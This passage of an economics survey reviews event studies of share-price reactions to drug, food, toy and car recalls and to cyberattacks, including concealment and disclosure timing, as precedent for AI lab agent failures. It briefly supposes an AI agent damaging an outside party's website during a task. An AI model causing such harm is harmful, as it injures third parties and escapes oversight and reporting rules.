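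The $8.68 billion total is harder to believe. That is a lot to lose over packaging rules when Americans spent about $1.2 billion a year on painkillers, even though the rules also covered other medicines. All 28 companies also faced the same news on the same dates, so anything else that depressed drug shares then would have inflated the total.

Dranove and Olsen (1994), in *The Economic Side Effects of Dangerous Drug Announcements*, examined an earlier case in which the whole industry suffered. In the early 1960s, companies recalled several dangerous drugs around the world. News of their side effects lowered the share prices of their makers and of the industry as a whole. Investors might have worried that other drugs were dangerous too, or that patients would think so. Alternatively, they might have foreseen the stricter and more expensive testing that the US Congress required in 1962. The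 two explanations make different predictions:

| Evidence | If investors feared for other drugs | If investors expected US testing rules | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales of other drugs | fall | no change | no change |
| Shares of European makers with little US business | fall | no change | no change |
| Rivals' shares after recalls in the 1970s and 1980s | fall | little change, as the rules were already in force | no fall |

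The European companies are the most useful comparison. They sold the same sort of product, so a general loss of faith in drugs should have hurt them, but they had little to fear from American testing rules. All three results favour regulation as the explanation. They don't completely rule out other costs specific to the United States, such as larger awards of damages by American courts, which would also have spared the European companies.

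The third result conflicts with Jarrell and Peltzman, who found that rivals' shares fell after drug recalls in roughly the same period. The two studies may have used different recalls, or Jarrell and Peltzman's results may reflect other news affecting the industry. The Tylenol case is easier to reconcile with Dranove and Olsen, since rivals' shares fell when new rules were under discussion.

Later evidence from patients also suggests that fear of similar drugs is real but limited. In September 1997, Pondimin and Redux, two ingredients of the slimming treatment fen-phen, came off the market because they could cause fatal side effects. Cawley and Rizzo, in *The Competitive Effects of Drug Withdrawals*, studied the remaining drugs of the same type. More of their existing patients gave up treatment (a contagion effect), but the competitive effect was larger, so use of the drugs rose overall.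 The fall in AI shares in September 2026 raises the same question of whether it reflected doubts about the products or an expectation of regulation.

### When the drug can't come back

Johnson & Johnson could put Tylenol in a safer package and sell it again, but Merck had no such remedy for Vioxx, a painkiller it withdrew in 2004 because the drug increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Vioxx was an extreme case, but withdrawals are not unusual. Zhang (2006) cites an FDA count of 14 prescription drugs withdrawn since 1996.

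The reputational penalty is especially easy to overstate when a company withdraws a drug. Suppose the drug would have earned the company $1 billion a year in profit for the five years left on its patent. At a discount rate of 10%, those profits were worth $3.8 billion. The company's market value falls by $8 billion. A researcher who subtracts only $0.5 billion for refunds and destroyed stock will attribute $7.5 billion to reputation. But the company would have lost the $3.8 billion even if its reputation were unharmed, because it can no longer sell the drug. If investors also expect it to pay $3 billion in damages to injured patients, only $0.7 billion of the fall can be attributed to reputation.

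After the withdrawal, patients sued Merck, alleging that it had known about the danger for years. When a company does conceal a danger, the concealment penalty is hard to separate from the direct cost, because the longer the company knowingly sells a dangerous drug, the more patients it injures and the more damages it may have to pay. Part of the penalty then appears in the accounts as ordinary damages, and a study that subtracts all the damages will leave out that part.

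Ahmed, Gardella and Nanda (2002), in *Wealth effect of drug withdrawals on firms and their competitors*, found significant losses at two points, first when reports of bad reactions to a drug appeared and again when the company withdrew it. An event study of the withdrawal alone would therefore understate the loss.

Losses were greater when a company abandoned a drug in advanced clinical trials than when it withdrew one already on sale, probably because a drug in trials has all its sales ahead of it, while an established drug has already earned part of its money. Losses were smaller when many companies withdrew the same type of drug, perhaps because investors blamed the type of drug and not the individual company. They were also smaller when substitutes were available, even though patients could then switch more easily. A drug with close competitors was probably earning less to begin with.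 Larger companies also lost less, as would be expected when one drug is a small part of the business.

Regulators' warnings can be costly for drug companies even when the drug stays on sale. Reason (2011) quotes research on FDA advisories, which tell the public about newly discovered risks. The affected companies' shares fell by an average of 3% in three days and 11% in five. Both falls are far larger than the average for an ordinary car recall. Most of the fall came after the third day, which is strange because investors usually react to public news at once. A few companies with other troubles may have made the average fall larger. The companies also spent less on promoting the drugs to doctors, so their own decisions may have caused some of the lost sales.

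### How long companies wait

In the Tylenol case, the public knew about the danger before the company acted. More often, a drug maker receives scattered reports of harm and has to decide whether they justify a recall. *Short-termism, Bad News Disclosure, and Public Health* (Kim, 2023) studies whether stock market pressure affects how long companies wait.

Outsiders usually can't tell whether a silent company is hiding bad news or has none. To address this, Kim used an FDA database of adverse event reports, which record harm that patients suffered while taking a drug, whether or not the drug caused it. The date of the first report shows when the company could have known of a possible problem. Kim matched reports from January 2012 to September 2017 with recall records and measured the time between the two.

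Kim used three signs that a company was under short-term pressure. It often beat analysts' profit forecasts by two cents a share or less, its largest institutional investors held an unusually small part of its shares, or it often bought back shares when it would otherwise have narrowly missed a profit target. The analysis then compared companies that made the same drug:

chance of recall today = baseline for that drug × exp(β₁ × pressure + β₂ × log of number of reports + β₃ × seriousness + other company characteristics)

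The factor exp(β₁) is how much pressure multiplies the chance that a company recalls a drug on a given day, if it has not already done so. A value of 1 means no difference. Kim's estimates for the three measures were 0.52, 0.35 and 0.23, so companies under pressure were 48% to 77.5% less likely to recall the drug on any given day. They also had 10% to 48% more adverse event reports per drug, which Kim takes as a sign that delay harmed patients.

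Shares of the companies that were slowest to issue a recall did worse after it. Kim divided the recalls into five groups by the time since the first report and compared each company's share price with the market. Before the recalls, the fastest and slowest groups did not differ significantly. Afterwards, the slowest group did worse than the fastest by 7 percentage points over 30 days and by 13 over 60. The difference in monthly returns was no longer significant after three years.

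The measure of delay is doubtful, so this apparent penalty may not be for delay. Companies recall drugs for many reasons, which may be unrelated to the first side-effect report. In one of Kim's own examples, Bristol-Myers Squibb recalled some of its blood thinner Eliquis in 2017 after one customer found weaker tablets in a bottle labelled as 5 mg. That was a packing error, so the time since the first side-effect report doesn't measure how quickly the company responded to it. Recalls were also rare. After more than five years, companies that often used buybacks to reach their targets had recalled about one in 1,000 of the drugs in the data, compared with about three in 1,000 for the rest. The lower rate could mean that those companies made fewer manufacturing errors, not that they hid more problems.

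The extra reports are also ambiguous, because a drug that sells more will receive more reports even if it is no more dangerous. Kim controlled for company size but not for sales of the individual drug.

The Eliquis case illustrates how a company can respond quickly to one kind of bad news and slowly to another. Bristol-Myers Squibb acted on a mislabelled bottle after one complaint, but did not add a newly identified risk to the drug's prescribing information until April 2021. Kim regards the delay as reluctance to disclose. Carmakers behaved somewhat similarly in Rupp and Taylor's study, where they were more likely to volunteer inexpensive recalls.

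If Kim's interpretation is right, investors tempt managers to delay recalls and then penalize the delay. A manager who has to meet a profit target this quarter can postpone a recall and hope that the reports never make one necessary. If they do, the company takes a larger loss later, and shareholders bear much of it.

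## Recalls of food, toys and other consumer goods

When a company recalls meat or poultry in the United States, the Department of Agriculture grades the recall by how dangerous the product is. Class I products have a reasonable chance of causing serious illness or death, for example from *Salmonella* or *Listeria*. Class II products have a remote chance of causing harm, as with small amounts of an undeclared allergen that usually causes mild reactions. Class III products, such as meat containing too much water, break the rules but will not harm anyone. Researchers can use these grades to test whether investors punish companies for admitting any fault or only dangerous ones.

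### Meat recalls

Investors in meat companies seem to react to recalls mainly when the hazard is serious. Thomsen and McKenzie (2001), in *Market Incentives for Safe Foods*, studied recalls from 1982 to 1998 and found significant shareholder losses when the hazard was serious, but no evidence of losses when it was less severe.

Pozo and Schroeder (2015), in *Costs of Meat and Poultry Recalls to Food Firms*, estimated the size of the loss. Of 1,271 recalls between 1994 and 2013, they identified 163 by 31 listed companies, of which 115 were Class I, 39 Class II and 9 Class III.

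| Trading days after the announcement | Average CAR, all recalls | Average CAR, Class I |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.01% | −0.08% |
| 1 | −0.10% | −0.27%* |
| 5 | −0.63%* | −1.15%* |
| 20 | −1.05%* | −1.64%* |

*Significantly below zero at the 10% level, a looser standard than the usual 5%.

By the fifth day after a Class I recall, the average company had lost 1.15% of its value. Pozo and Schroeder put this loss at $109 million, which implies a company worth about $9.4 billion. Elsewhere they give the average company's value as $4 billion, probably using an average that gives less weight to the largest companies. A 1.15% loss would then be $46 million. The 48 recalls in the two milder classes had no significant effect. The averages imply that shares rose by about 0.6% over the five days after these recalls, presumably by chance.

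The value of the recalled meat can explain little of the loss. The listed companies recalled about 278 million pounds. Even if all of it had been Class I and worth $3 a pound, the average Class I recall would have destroyed about $7 million of product. The rest of the $109 million combines damages paid to people who fell ill, lost sales and the cost of winning customers back, which Pozo and Schroeder do not separate. Winning customers back can be expensive. According to Amber Waves, a Department of Agriculture magazine, the hot dog maker Bil Mar spent more than $100 million between 1998 and 2000 to improve food safety and persuade consumers that it had.

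Share prices fell gradually after a Class I recall, with only about a quarter of the five-day loss appearing by the end of the first day after the announcement. News coverage may account for some of the delay, since each extra article in the first five days was associated with a further loss of 0.10%. But journalists write more about outbreaks that make people seriously ill, so some of that loss may reflect the severity of the outbreak rather than the publicity.

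Larger recalls also cost more, and larger companies lost less, as in the drug studies. Recent experience made the biggest difference. Companies that had had a recall in the past year did 1.29 percentage points better over five days than companies that had not. Pozo and Schroeder suggest that investors trust a company that has shown it can handle a recall. Investors may also have been less surprised, since Tyson Foods alone accounted for 35 of the recalls. The result also fits Jovanovic's model, in which a company has little reputation left to lose just after a recall.

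Once Pozo and Schroeder controlled for all these factors, the hazard class no longer significantly predicted the loss. Serious recalls probably tend to be larger and better publicised, so the controls for size and publicity probably absorbed part of the effect of severity. Still, the result does not show whether investors respond to the official grade or to the outbreak behind it.

Bernon and colleagues used one three-class scale for all industries and found a much larger difference between grave and mild recalls. But drug recalls made up 24 of their 46 gravest cases and only 15 of their 167 mildest, so part of that difference may be due to industry (drugs versus cars) rather than severity. Their 21 food recalls had an average cumulative abnormal return of −0.16%, but with so few cases the true loss could be as large as 1%.

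### How an official grade could help

Investors may not believe a company that describes its own fault as minor, because it has an obvious motive to say so. Suppose that one fault in five is grave and costs a company 5% of its value, while the rest cost nothing. If investors can't tell which faults are grave, every announcement lowers the share price by the average, 1%. A company with a trivial fault then loses 1% by announcing it and would do better to keep quiet. If investors trust an official grade, announcing a trivial fault costs nothing and announcing a grave one costs the full 5%.

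A trusted grade therefore removes the penalty for reporting small faults but increases the penalty for reporting large ones. Grades are less useful if regulators give most incidents the top one. Nearly three-quarters of meat recalls between 1994 and 2013 were Class I, so investors could learn little from the class about which recalls were the worst. When an AI lab publishes an agent failure without an independent grade, investors have to judge its severity mainly from the facts the lab chose to include.

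### The 2007 toy recalls

Part of a company's loss depends on how customers react, which researchers could observe directly after a wave of toy recalls in 2007. That year the US Consumer Product Safety Commission issued 276 recalls of toys and other children's products, up from 152 the year before. Most of the recalled toys contained too much lead, and almost all came from factories in China. In a Harris poll that October, 91% of American adults had heard about the recalls, and a third said they would buy fewer toys that Christmas.

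*Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects* (Freedman, Kearney and Lederman, 2009) used monthly sales of infant and preschool toys from 2005 to 2007. Sales of the recalled toys were of little use, because shops removed the toys at once and 78% were no longer on active sale anyway. The study therefore examined the toys that stayed on the shelves. It grouped these by maker and type, then tested whether their Christmas sales in 2007 were lower than expected from earlier sales.

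Makers that had recalled a certain type of toy sold about 30% less of that type at Christmas. Makers with no recalls at all also sold about 25% less than in 2005. Any sales they gained from parents switching to them were much smaller than the sales they lost because of other makers' recalls.

The 25% figure comes from comparing one year with another, so it includes the effects of anything else that reduced toy sales in 2007. A general slump in spending is an unlikely explanation, because video game sales rose by about 43% that year and book sales were flat. Some families may have bought video games instead of toys, but probably not for toddlers.

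A recall of one type of toy did no extra harm to sales of the maker's other types, which sold better than toys from makers without recalls. Freedman and colleagues suggest several explanations. Parents may have thought the fault was limited to one type of toy, or they may not have known which company made which toys. Someone avoiding Mattel might still have bought a Fisher-Price toy without realising that Mattel made it. Large makers may also have spent money repairing their reputations or steering customers towards unaffected toys.

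Whatever the explanation, the toy makers had less reason to be careful than the 30% figure suggests. A small company could lose a quarter of its Christmas sales even if it had kept lead out of its toys, and a large company whose toys did contain lead could make up some of its losses elsewhere.

Parents had some reason to distrust the whole industry, because most toy makers relied on Chinese factories. *Product Recall*, a 2024 review of marketing research by Astvansh, Antia and Tellis, describes a case of narrower damage. Mackalski and Belisle (2015) compared sales in two cities affected by the butter company Land O'Lakes' 2003 recall of salted butter with sales in two unaffected cities. The recall reduced sales of the company's other spreads, which carried the same brand name. Sales of shops' own-label margarine also fell for a week, but sales of four rival margarine brands did not.

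Share prices fell across the toy industry as well, perhaps because investors expected new rules. Congress did tighten the law in 2008, but expected rules can't explain why parents bought fewer toys. After the drug recalls that Dranove and Olsen studied, by contrast, sales of other drugs did not fall.

### Companies that recalled before anyone reported harm

A company that recalls a product before anyone has reported harm comes close to voluntary disclosure. Chen, Ganesan and Liu (2009), in *Does a Firm's Product-Recall Strategy Affect Its Financial Value?*, studied 153 recalls of consumer goods in the United States between 1996 and 2007. They called a recall proactive if the company announced it before anyone reported a safety incident, and passive otherwise. By this definition, even the Tylenol recall was passive, because people had already died.

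The companies that acted early did worse. According to Astvansh and colleagues' summary of the results, proactive recalls had a statistically significant average abnormal return of −0.59% on the day of the announcement, while passive recalls averaged +0.10%, which was indistinguishable from zero. For a company worth $10 billion, the difference is about $69 million.

Chen and colleagues think that investors take a quick recall as a sign of a serious fault. The company knows more about the fault than investors do, and a recall is expensive. If the company recalls a product before anyone has reported harm, investors may infer that it expects to lose far more by waiting.

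If that inference is correct, the lower share price may reflect how serious the fault is rather than a penalty for acting early. Companies may act sooner when a fault is serious, and serious faults lower the share price however the company handles them. Chen and colleagues controlled for the type of hazard and the number of units recalled, but a company's engineers know more about a fault than these measures capture.

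The one-day window is another weakness. Reports of harm may already have lowered the share price before a passive recall, while a proactive recall is more likely to surprise investors. Some losses may also have come after the window, as they did in the meat recalls.

Another study of consumer goods indirectly supports Chen and colleagues. *Impacts of Chief Marketing Officer in Product Recalls* (Liu, Liu, Luo and Wang, 2023) examined 380 recalls by 134 listed American companies. Companies with a chief marketing officer recalled their products sooner and after fewer reports of harm, yet their shares fell more. The larger fall may have nothing to do with speed, since companies that appoint a chief marketing officer may depend more on their brands and so have more to lose.

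### Companies that waited

*Does It Pay to Recall Your Product Early?* (Eilert et al., 2017) found that investors punished carmakers for delaying recalls. The study followed 381 defect investigations by the US car regulator between 1999 and 2012, of which 201 led to a recall, and measured abnormal returns from two days before each recall to two days after. The average reaction was not significant, but companies lost more the longer they had waited, according to *Moore School research finds more severe product issues typically delay recalls* (Vath, 2017).

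Companies took longer to recall products with more severe defects. Satish Jayachandran, one of the researchers, gave two possible reasons: companies don't want to admit serious problems, and serious problems take longer to investigate. Severity could distort this result as easily as it could distort Chen and colleagues' finding, but in the opposite direction. If severe defects take longer to recall and also cost more, slow recalls will appear to cost more even if investors don't care about delay. Eilert and colleagues allowed for severity, but their measure is also unlikely to have captured everything the companies knew.

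The largest study of recall delays covers medical devices. *CEO Stock Ownership, Recall Timing, and Stock Market Penalties*, by Ujjal Kumar Mukherjee and three co-authors, examined 2,144 recalls by 50 listed companies between 2002 and 2015. Delay increased the loss in market value, particularly when the defect was severe. Mukherjee says in the University of Illinois' *Paper: CEO stock ownership affects medical device recall timing* that waiting an extra three weeks nearly doubles the loss on average, but that the effect is not significant for mild defects.

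Each extra three weeks of delay must add less to the loss as delays get longer. Astvansh and colleagues found delays of up to 895 days in the FDA's recall records, with an average of 61. If the loss kept growing by the same amount every three weeks, the slowest recall would cost about forty times as much as an average one. Astvansh and colleagues had to obtain those records through a freedom of information request, so many investors may not have known how long a company had waited. Investors may have been reacting to the results of the delay, such as more faulty devices in use and more injured patients to compensate.

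Other comparisons are just as mixed. Zhao and colleagues (2013), whom Bernon and colleagues cite, found that Chinese investors punished passive recalls more. Gao and colleagues found that carmakers' shares fell further when the regulator started the recall than when the company did. Liu, Shankar and Yun found that starting a recall voluntarily made no difference to the immediate loss and helped only in the long term.

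| Study | Recalls | Comparison | Which did worse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 153, consumer goods | before or after the first report of harm | before |
| Zhao and colleagues | several industries in China | proactive or passive | passive |
| Bernon and colleagues | 234, several industries | proactive or passive | no significant difference |
| Gao and colleagues | 105, cars | started by the company or the regulator | regulator |
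| Liu, Shankar and Yun | 280, cars | voluntary or not | no difference at first, involuntary later |
| Eilert and colleagues | 201, cars | shorter or longer delay | longer |
| *CEO Stock Ownership, Recall Timing, and Stock Market Penalties* | 2,144, medical devices | shorter or longer delay | longer |

Both studies could be right, because investors knew different things in each. In Chen and colleagues' study, a proactive recall of a household product was probably the first that investors had heard of the fault, so it was simply bad news. The car regulator's investigations are public, so investors in Eilert and colleagues' study already knew that a car might be defective and could see how long the maker was taking to act. A company that alone knows about a fault in its product is more like the companies Chen and colleagues studied.

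Results in the wider literature are mixed. In their review, Astvansh and colleagues report that most studies find a fall in the recalling company's shares, but the estimates range from −0.24% to −17.36%, and some studies find no significant effect. In one study of food recalls, shares rose by 6.06%. The extreme estimates are poor guides to ordinary recalls. The 17.36% loss, for instance, comes from a study of the major scandal over Firestone tyres fitted to Ford Explorers. The reviewers found no meta-analysis, or statistical pooling, of these studies, and they list the best time to announce a recall as an open question.

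### Why companies still wait

The medical device companies were slower to start recalls when their chief executives owned more of the shares, although these executives should be the quickest to act if delay is so expensive. Mukherjee reports that when the chief executive's stake was 2% larger, the company took 26 days longer to start a recall. According to the abstract, the pattern was stronger for severe defects.

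These executives may have misjudged the cost of waiting. But the share-price comparisons in the table cover only faults that ended in a recall, so they leave out any gains to companies that kept quiet and never had to recall the product. Waiting could therefore be profitable on average even if it makes the eventual recalls more expensive, and an executive with a large stake would have more to gain from taking the chance.

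Publicity can also encourage companies to delay recalls. *Before It's Too Late* models a manufacturer that times a recall to maximise its profit, and finds supporting evidence in data from the car industry. The manufacturer is more likely to consider delaying if it notices the defect early, probably because most of the product's sales are still to come, or if media coverage would hurt sales more. Harsh coverage may therefore give companies a reason both to prevent faults and to put off announcing the ones they find.

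Companies may gain by letting a competitor recall first. *Recall campaign timing*, which covers American car recalls from 2010 to 2015, found that carmakers benefited from recalling after their competitors, but the benefit shrank the longer they waited. Javadinia, Gill and Jayachandran (2023), as summarised by Astvansh and colleagues, studied 497 large car recalls and also found that investors reacted less harshly to a recall when others in the industry were fresh in their minds. If every company waits for another to recall first, customers keep using the faulty products.

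## Data breaches and cyberattacks

In a data breach, an intruder gets information that a company was supposed to protect. Only the intruder and the company may know about it, whereas the owner of a faulty toy or car eventually sees it fail. Much of the harm falls on third parties, such as customers whose card numbers or medical records are stolen. American companies also had discretion for years over which attacks to disclose to investors, until regulators adopted a reporting deadline in 2023.

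Data breaches are the nearest precedent for agent failures at AI labs because labs are software companies too, outsiders can't see most of what goes wrong inside them, and the people an agent harms may not be the lab's customers. The main difference is that a breach usually starts with a criminal, while in an agent failure the company's own product does the damage. Investors may therefore blame a lab more than a breached company, as they seem to have blamed airlines more for crashes that were the airline's fault.

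### Small average losses

Event studies of cyberattacks usually find that share prices fall a little. *The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News* (Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali, 2025) covers 776 news reports of attacks on US-listed companies between 2012 and 2022. It estimates expected returns with a market model extended to account for company size and for whether shares are cheap or expensive. The average abnormal return was −0.15% on the day of the news and −0.30% over three days. Both figures were statistically significant, but the averages over 11 and 21 days were not.

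Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali estimate a first-day loss of $309 million per attack by multiplying 0.15% by the companies' average market value of $206 billion. This probably overstates the loss because smaller companies lost a larger share of their value. When widely read media covered an attack, companies with below-median assets lost 0.79% over three days, compared with 0.06% for larger companies.

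Companies lost 0.79% over three days after their first attack, compared with 0.14% after later ones. Meat companies similarly lost less from a recall if they had had another in the past year. Companies with strong privacy policies lost about 1.5 percentage points more after an attack than others did, perhaps because they had more reputation to lose. The sample contained only 18 severe attacks, too few to show whether severity matters.

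Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues, in *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, found larger losses over the same years but drew a more sceptical conclusion. They filtered 106,248 news headlines down to 167 incidents at 73 companies. The average loss over three days was between 0.7% and 0.9%, depending on the method. In a subset of 126 incidents, it was 0.84%, or 2.6 standard errors from zero on a conventional test. When they corrected the test for two biases, that fell to 1.2 standard errors, well short of significance.

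### Two ways to mistake noise for an effect

The first bias arises because share prices often become more volatile around an incident, even if they don't fall on average. For example, one company's shares may rise when investors learn that it lost only a few old passwords, while another's may drop when they learn that it lost customers' medical records. If a test assumes ordinary volatility, some of this extra movement will look like evidence of a loss.

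Suppose abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 2% in ordinary periods and 3% around incidents, and the average loss over 126 incidents is 0.5%. The ordinary figure gives a standard error of 0.18% (2% divided by the square root of 126), so the loss looks highly significant at 2.8 standard errors from zero. The correct standard error, based on the 3% figure, is 0.27%, which puts the loss only 1.9 standard errors from zero. To account for the higher volatility around incidents, researchers divide each company's abnormal return by its usual volatility, then measure how widely these scaled returns vary around the incidents.

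The second bias arises because companies' abnormal returns can move together. If two software companies report breaches in a week when investors are selling software shares, both will seem to have lost value because of their breaches. The study then counts one piece of bad luck as two pieces of evidence. The test that Maréchal and colleagues used corrects for both biases:

t = (A × √n) / (s × √(1 + (n − 1) × r))

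A is the average scaled abnormal return, n is the number of companies, s is the standard deviation of the scaled returns around the incidents, and r is the average correlation between companies' abnormal returns. The average correlation in this study was only 0.012, but in a sample of 100 companies even that would increase the standard error by 48%, so the sample would provide only as much evidence as 46 independent companies.

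The correction for correlation may be too strong. Shares that move together on the same day distort the average only if the companies' incidents happen at about the same time, and these 126 incidents were spread over almost nine years. Removing this part of the correction would raise the result from 1.2 standard errors to between 1.5 and 1.9, depending on whether n counts companies or incidents. That is still below the usual significance threshold of 1.96.

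The corrections also leave the estimated loss unchanged. At 1.2 standard errors, the average loss of 0.84% has a margin of error of roughly 1.3 percentage points either way, so the true effect could be zero or a loss of 2%. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali's estimate of 0.30% is well within that range, so the two studies' results differ less in the size of the loss than in whether it is statistically significant.

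Data breaches may reduce a company's value more than other incidents, such as ransomware attacks. Maréchal and colleagues estimate that breaches cost companies about 1.3% of their value, or $1.9 billion on average, though the median loss was only $105 million. They tested ten types of incident, so one could easily look significant by chance. But an earlier study they cite, by Campbell and colleagues in 2003, also found significant losses only when intruders had reached confidential data.

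Only one of the two biases could affect Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali's result. Their test uses the actual spread of returns around the attacks, but it treats all 776 reports as independent. A standard error just 14% larger would make the three-day loss statistically insignificant. Repeated coverage of the same attacks could increase the error that much, since it would take only about 110 pairs of reports on the same company and the same days, out of about 300,000 possible pairs.

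Both biases could also affect the older recall studies. Recalls range from wrong labels to lethal defects, so share prices probably vary more than usual around them. That would help explain why unusually many of the car recalls in Stephan's sample moved the share price significantly, even though the average effect was close to zero. Correlation is especially concerning when one event affects many companies at once, as the packaging rules did after the Tylenol poisonings. A study that ignored these problems may have estimated the average effect correctly but understated its uncertainty.

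### The American reporting rule

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, issued guidance on disclosing cyberattacks in 2011 and 2018. It adopted a stricter rule on 26 July 2023 by three votes to two, according to JD Supra. Listed companies must now describe any material cyber incident and its likely impact under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form for announcing important events between regular reports. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important.

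A company must file under Item 1.05 within four business days of when it decides that the incident is material, not when it discovers the intrusion. It can wait longer if disclosure would seriously endanger national security or public safety. According to Loeb & Loeb, an SEC official urged companies in May 2024 to use Item 1.05 only for material incidents, so a filing under this item should now indicate that the company considers the incident serious.

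The rule would probably miss many agent failures. It defines an incident as an unauthorized event on a company's own information systems that endangers those systems or the information in them. If a lab's agent damaged someone else's website, the lab's own systems might be unharmed. Materiality also depends on what matters to investors, and a failure could seriously hurt outsiders without much affecting the value of a trillion-dollar company.

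*Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents* (Block, 2025) covers 54 filings that 36 companies had made under Item 1.05 by 12 November 2025. The companies' shares fell by an average of 3.07% between the day before the filing and five trading days after it. That is about ten times the three-day loss in Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali's study, as might be expected if companies file only about serious incidents. But shares in companies worth less than $2 billion fell by an average of 7.49%, while shares in larger companies rose by 0.43%.

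Block used raw returns, without subtracting the movement of the market, but this seems to have made little difference. *Impact of cybersecurity incidents on stock prices* (Ostertág and Stanek) examined 48 filings up to June 2025 and found that share prices fell by an average of 3.09% after five days, or 3.12% relative to other shares in the same sector.

A few extreme cases are a bigger problem because they inflate the average fall in Ostertág and Stanek's sample. The four filings by industrial companies were followed by an average fall of 21.4%, compared with about 1.4% for the other 44. Two companies went bankrupt soon after their incidents. One lost nearly 62% of its value on the eighth day after its filing, for reasons not directly linked to the incident.

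Block also counted every filing as a separate incident, including three by the electronics maker Key Tronic. All three have the same event date, 6 May 2024, in Ostertág and Stanek's list, so the second and third were almost certainly updates on the first. Counting updates as new incidents inflates the sample size.

The gap between small and large companies may also be exaggerated. Block appears to have sorted companies by their market value at the time of the study, not of the filing. A company whose shares collapsed after the filing would be more likely to count as small, which would make the small group look worse even if size made no difference.

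### Attacks that companies kept quiet

Most studies of cyberattacks rely on incidents that the companies announced. *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) compared such incidents with attacks that companies had kept quiet until someone else revealed them. It combined two databases to find 276 attacks on 156 listed US companies between 2010 and 2015.

They counted an attack as disclosed if the company announced it before outsiders discovered it or at the same time. They counted it as withheld if outsiders discovered it after the company had known about it for at least two days without announcing it. They could identify these cases because companies often say later when they first learned of an attack. The retailer Target, for example, suffered a breach of 40 million payment cards in November 2013 but confirmed it only three weeks later, after customers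 and card companies had revealed it. A third group contained attacks that outsiders discovered and the company either called immaterial or ignored.

Amir and colleagues subtracted the market's return from each share's return over two periods, both starting the day before the news:

| Attacks | Number | Up to 3 trading days after | Up to 30 trading days after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed by the company | 143 | −0.33% | −0.72% |
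| Withheld, then exposed by others | 47 | −1.47%* | −3.56%* |
| Exposed by others, immaterial according to the company | 86 | +0.27% | +0.95% |

*Significantly below zero at the 1% level.

For a company worth $10 billion, the longer-term figures amount to a loss of $72 million after it discloses an attack and $356 million after an attack it withheld is exposed. The $72 million loss is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The gap narrows when Amir and colleagues compare each share with others of similar size, valuation and recent performance, which they could do only for a smaller sample. In that comparison, the losses are 2.35% for withheld attacks and 0.46% for disclosed ones.

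The withheld attacks were probably worse to begin with, so the gap in share prices does not measure the penalty for concealment. Where companies later estimated the damage, it averaged 1.81% of market value for 13 withheld attacks and 0.62% for 19 disclosed ones. That difference of 1.2 percentage points is about as large as the gap in share prices after three days, so greater damage could explain all of that gap. It would leave about 1.6 points of the 30-day gap unexplained. The remainder could reflect lost trust in the managers, lawsuits over the secrecy, damage that the companies underestimated or, with so few estimates, chance.

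Amir and colleagues used differences in state law to try to separate the effect of secrecy from that of severity. About half of US states required companies to report certain breaches to the state's attorney general. Such a law should make a company less likely to hide an attack without making the attack any worse. Companies incorporated in those states withheld 11.8% of attacks, compared with 19.0% for companies incorporated elsewhere. If secrecy itself lowered share prices, companies in the states with reporting laws should have had smaller losses, after allowing for severity. They did not, so Amir and colleagues concluded that withholding by itself does not hurt returns.

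This test is too weak to settle the matter. The stricter states had only 51 attacks, and companies withheld about six of them. The estimates are also implausibly large and inconsistent. They imply that withholding an attack raises the share price by 20 percentage points over the shorter period and lowers it by 12 over the longer one.

The timing of the announcements is some evidence that investors punish companies more for being exposed by outsiders than for delaying. Twenty companies waited at least two weeks but still announced the attack themselves, and their shares did no worse than those of companies that announced sooner. When outsiders revealed an attack that a company had known about for more than two weeks, its shares fell by 4.83%, compared with 1.30% when it had known for less time. The difference between these two falls is significant only at the 10% level, and it may reflect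 the size of the attacks, since large ones take longer to investigate.

### What stays hidden

The results suggest that studies based on companies' own announcements understate the cost of cyberattacks, because companies announced the milder attacks and withheld worse ones. Amir and colleagues also use the two price falls to estimate how strongly investors must suspect an attack before managers will disclose it.

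But the 47 withheld attacks are only those that were eventually exposed, and nobody can measure how investors would have reacted to the ones that stayed secret. If outsiders mostly notice large attacks, the exposed cases are worse than the typical hidden one, and 3.56% overstates what exposure would usually cost. The figure may be too low, however, if companies work hardest to hide their worst attacks.

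Amir and colleagues estimated the share of breaches that become public by comparing known cases with counts from the telecoms company Verizon, which pools records from more than 70 organisations and leaves most victims anonymous. About 38% of breaches in the information industry became public, roughly eight times the average, which implies a share of only about 5% across all industries. The share is probably higher for listed companies, since Verizon also counts breaches at private companies, which have no stock-market shareholders to inform. Adjusting for differences between industries barely changed the estimated losses, but it can't correct for differences between exposed and hidden attacks within the same industry.

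Companies that withheld information about cyberattacks had fewer stock analysts following them and had reported more weaknesses in their financial controls than companies that disclosed attacks. They were also less likely to be technology companies, which made up 22% of the disclosing group and 9% of the withholding group. Amir and colleagues suggest that technology companies disclose more because they face a greater risk of lawsuits, or because they are better at finding and fixing breaches. If the same is true of AI labs, they may be more open about attacks than the average company in the sample.

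Companies seem to be less open when their managers hold more stock, as in the study of medical device recalls. Companies whose top five executives held more shares and options than the median withheld 33% of attacks, compared with 23% at the others. The attacks they withheld were also more severe than those they disclosed, which was not true of the other companies. Fear of lawsuits may be another motive. *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) says that companies usually justify silence by calling an attack immaterial, but that the real reason is probably the lawsuits that almost always follow disclosure.

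Withholding news of an attack can also give managers time to sell their own shares. Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found significant insider trading before withheld attacks became public, but less where state law clearly required companies to report. Lin and She (2025), in *Timely Cybersecurity Disclosure and Information Manipulation*, found a spike in insider sales during the ten days before the date companies gave for discovering a breach. This suggests that some companies knew earlier than they admitted. If so, some attacks that look promptly disclosed were withheld, and companies can easily evade a legal deadline that depends on their own account of what they knew.

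## AI failures at companies already on the stock market

Listed American companies have four business days to report a cyberattack they judge material, but no equivalent deadline covers AI failures. Most of what the public knows about these failures comes from journalists, so researchers have compared press reports with companies' filings to see how much investors learn from the companies themselves.

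### What companies tell their investors

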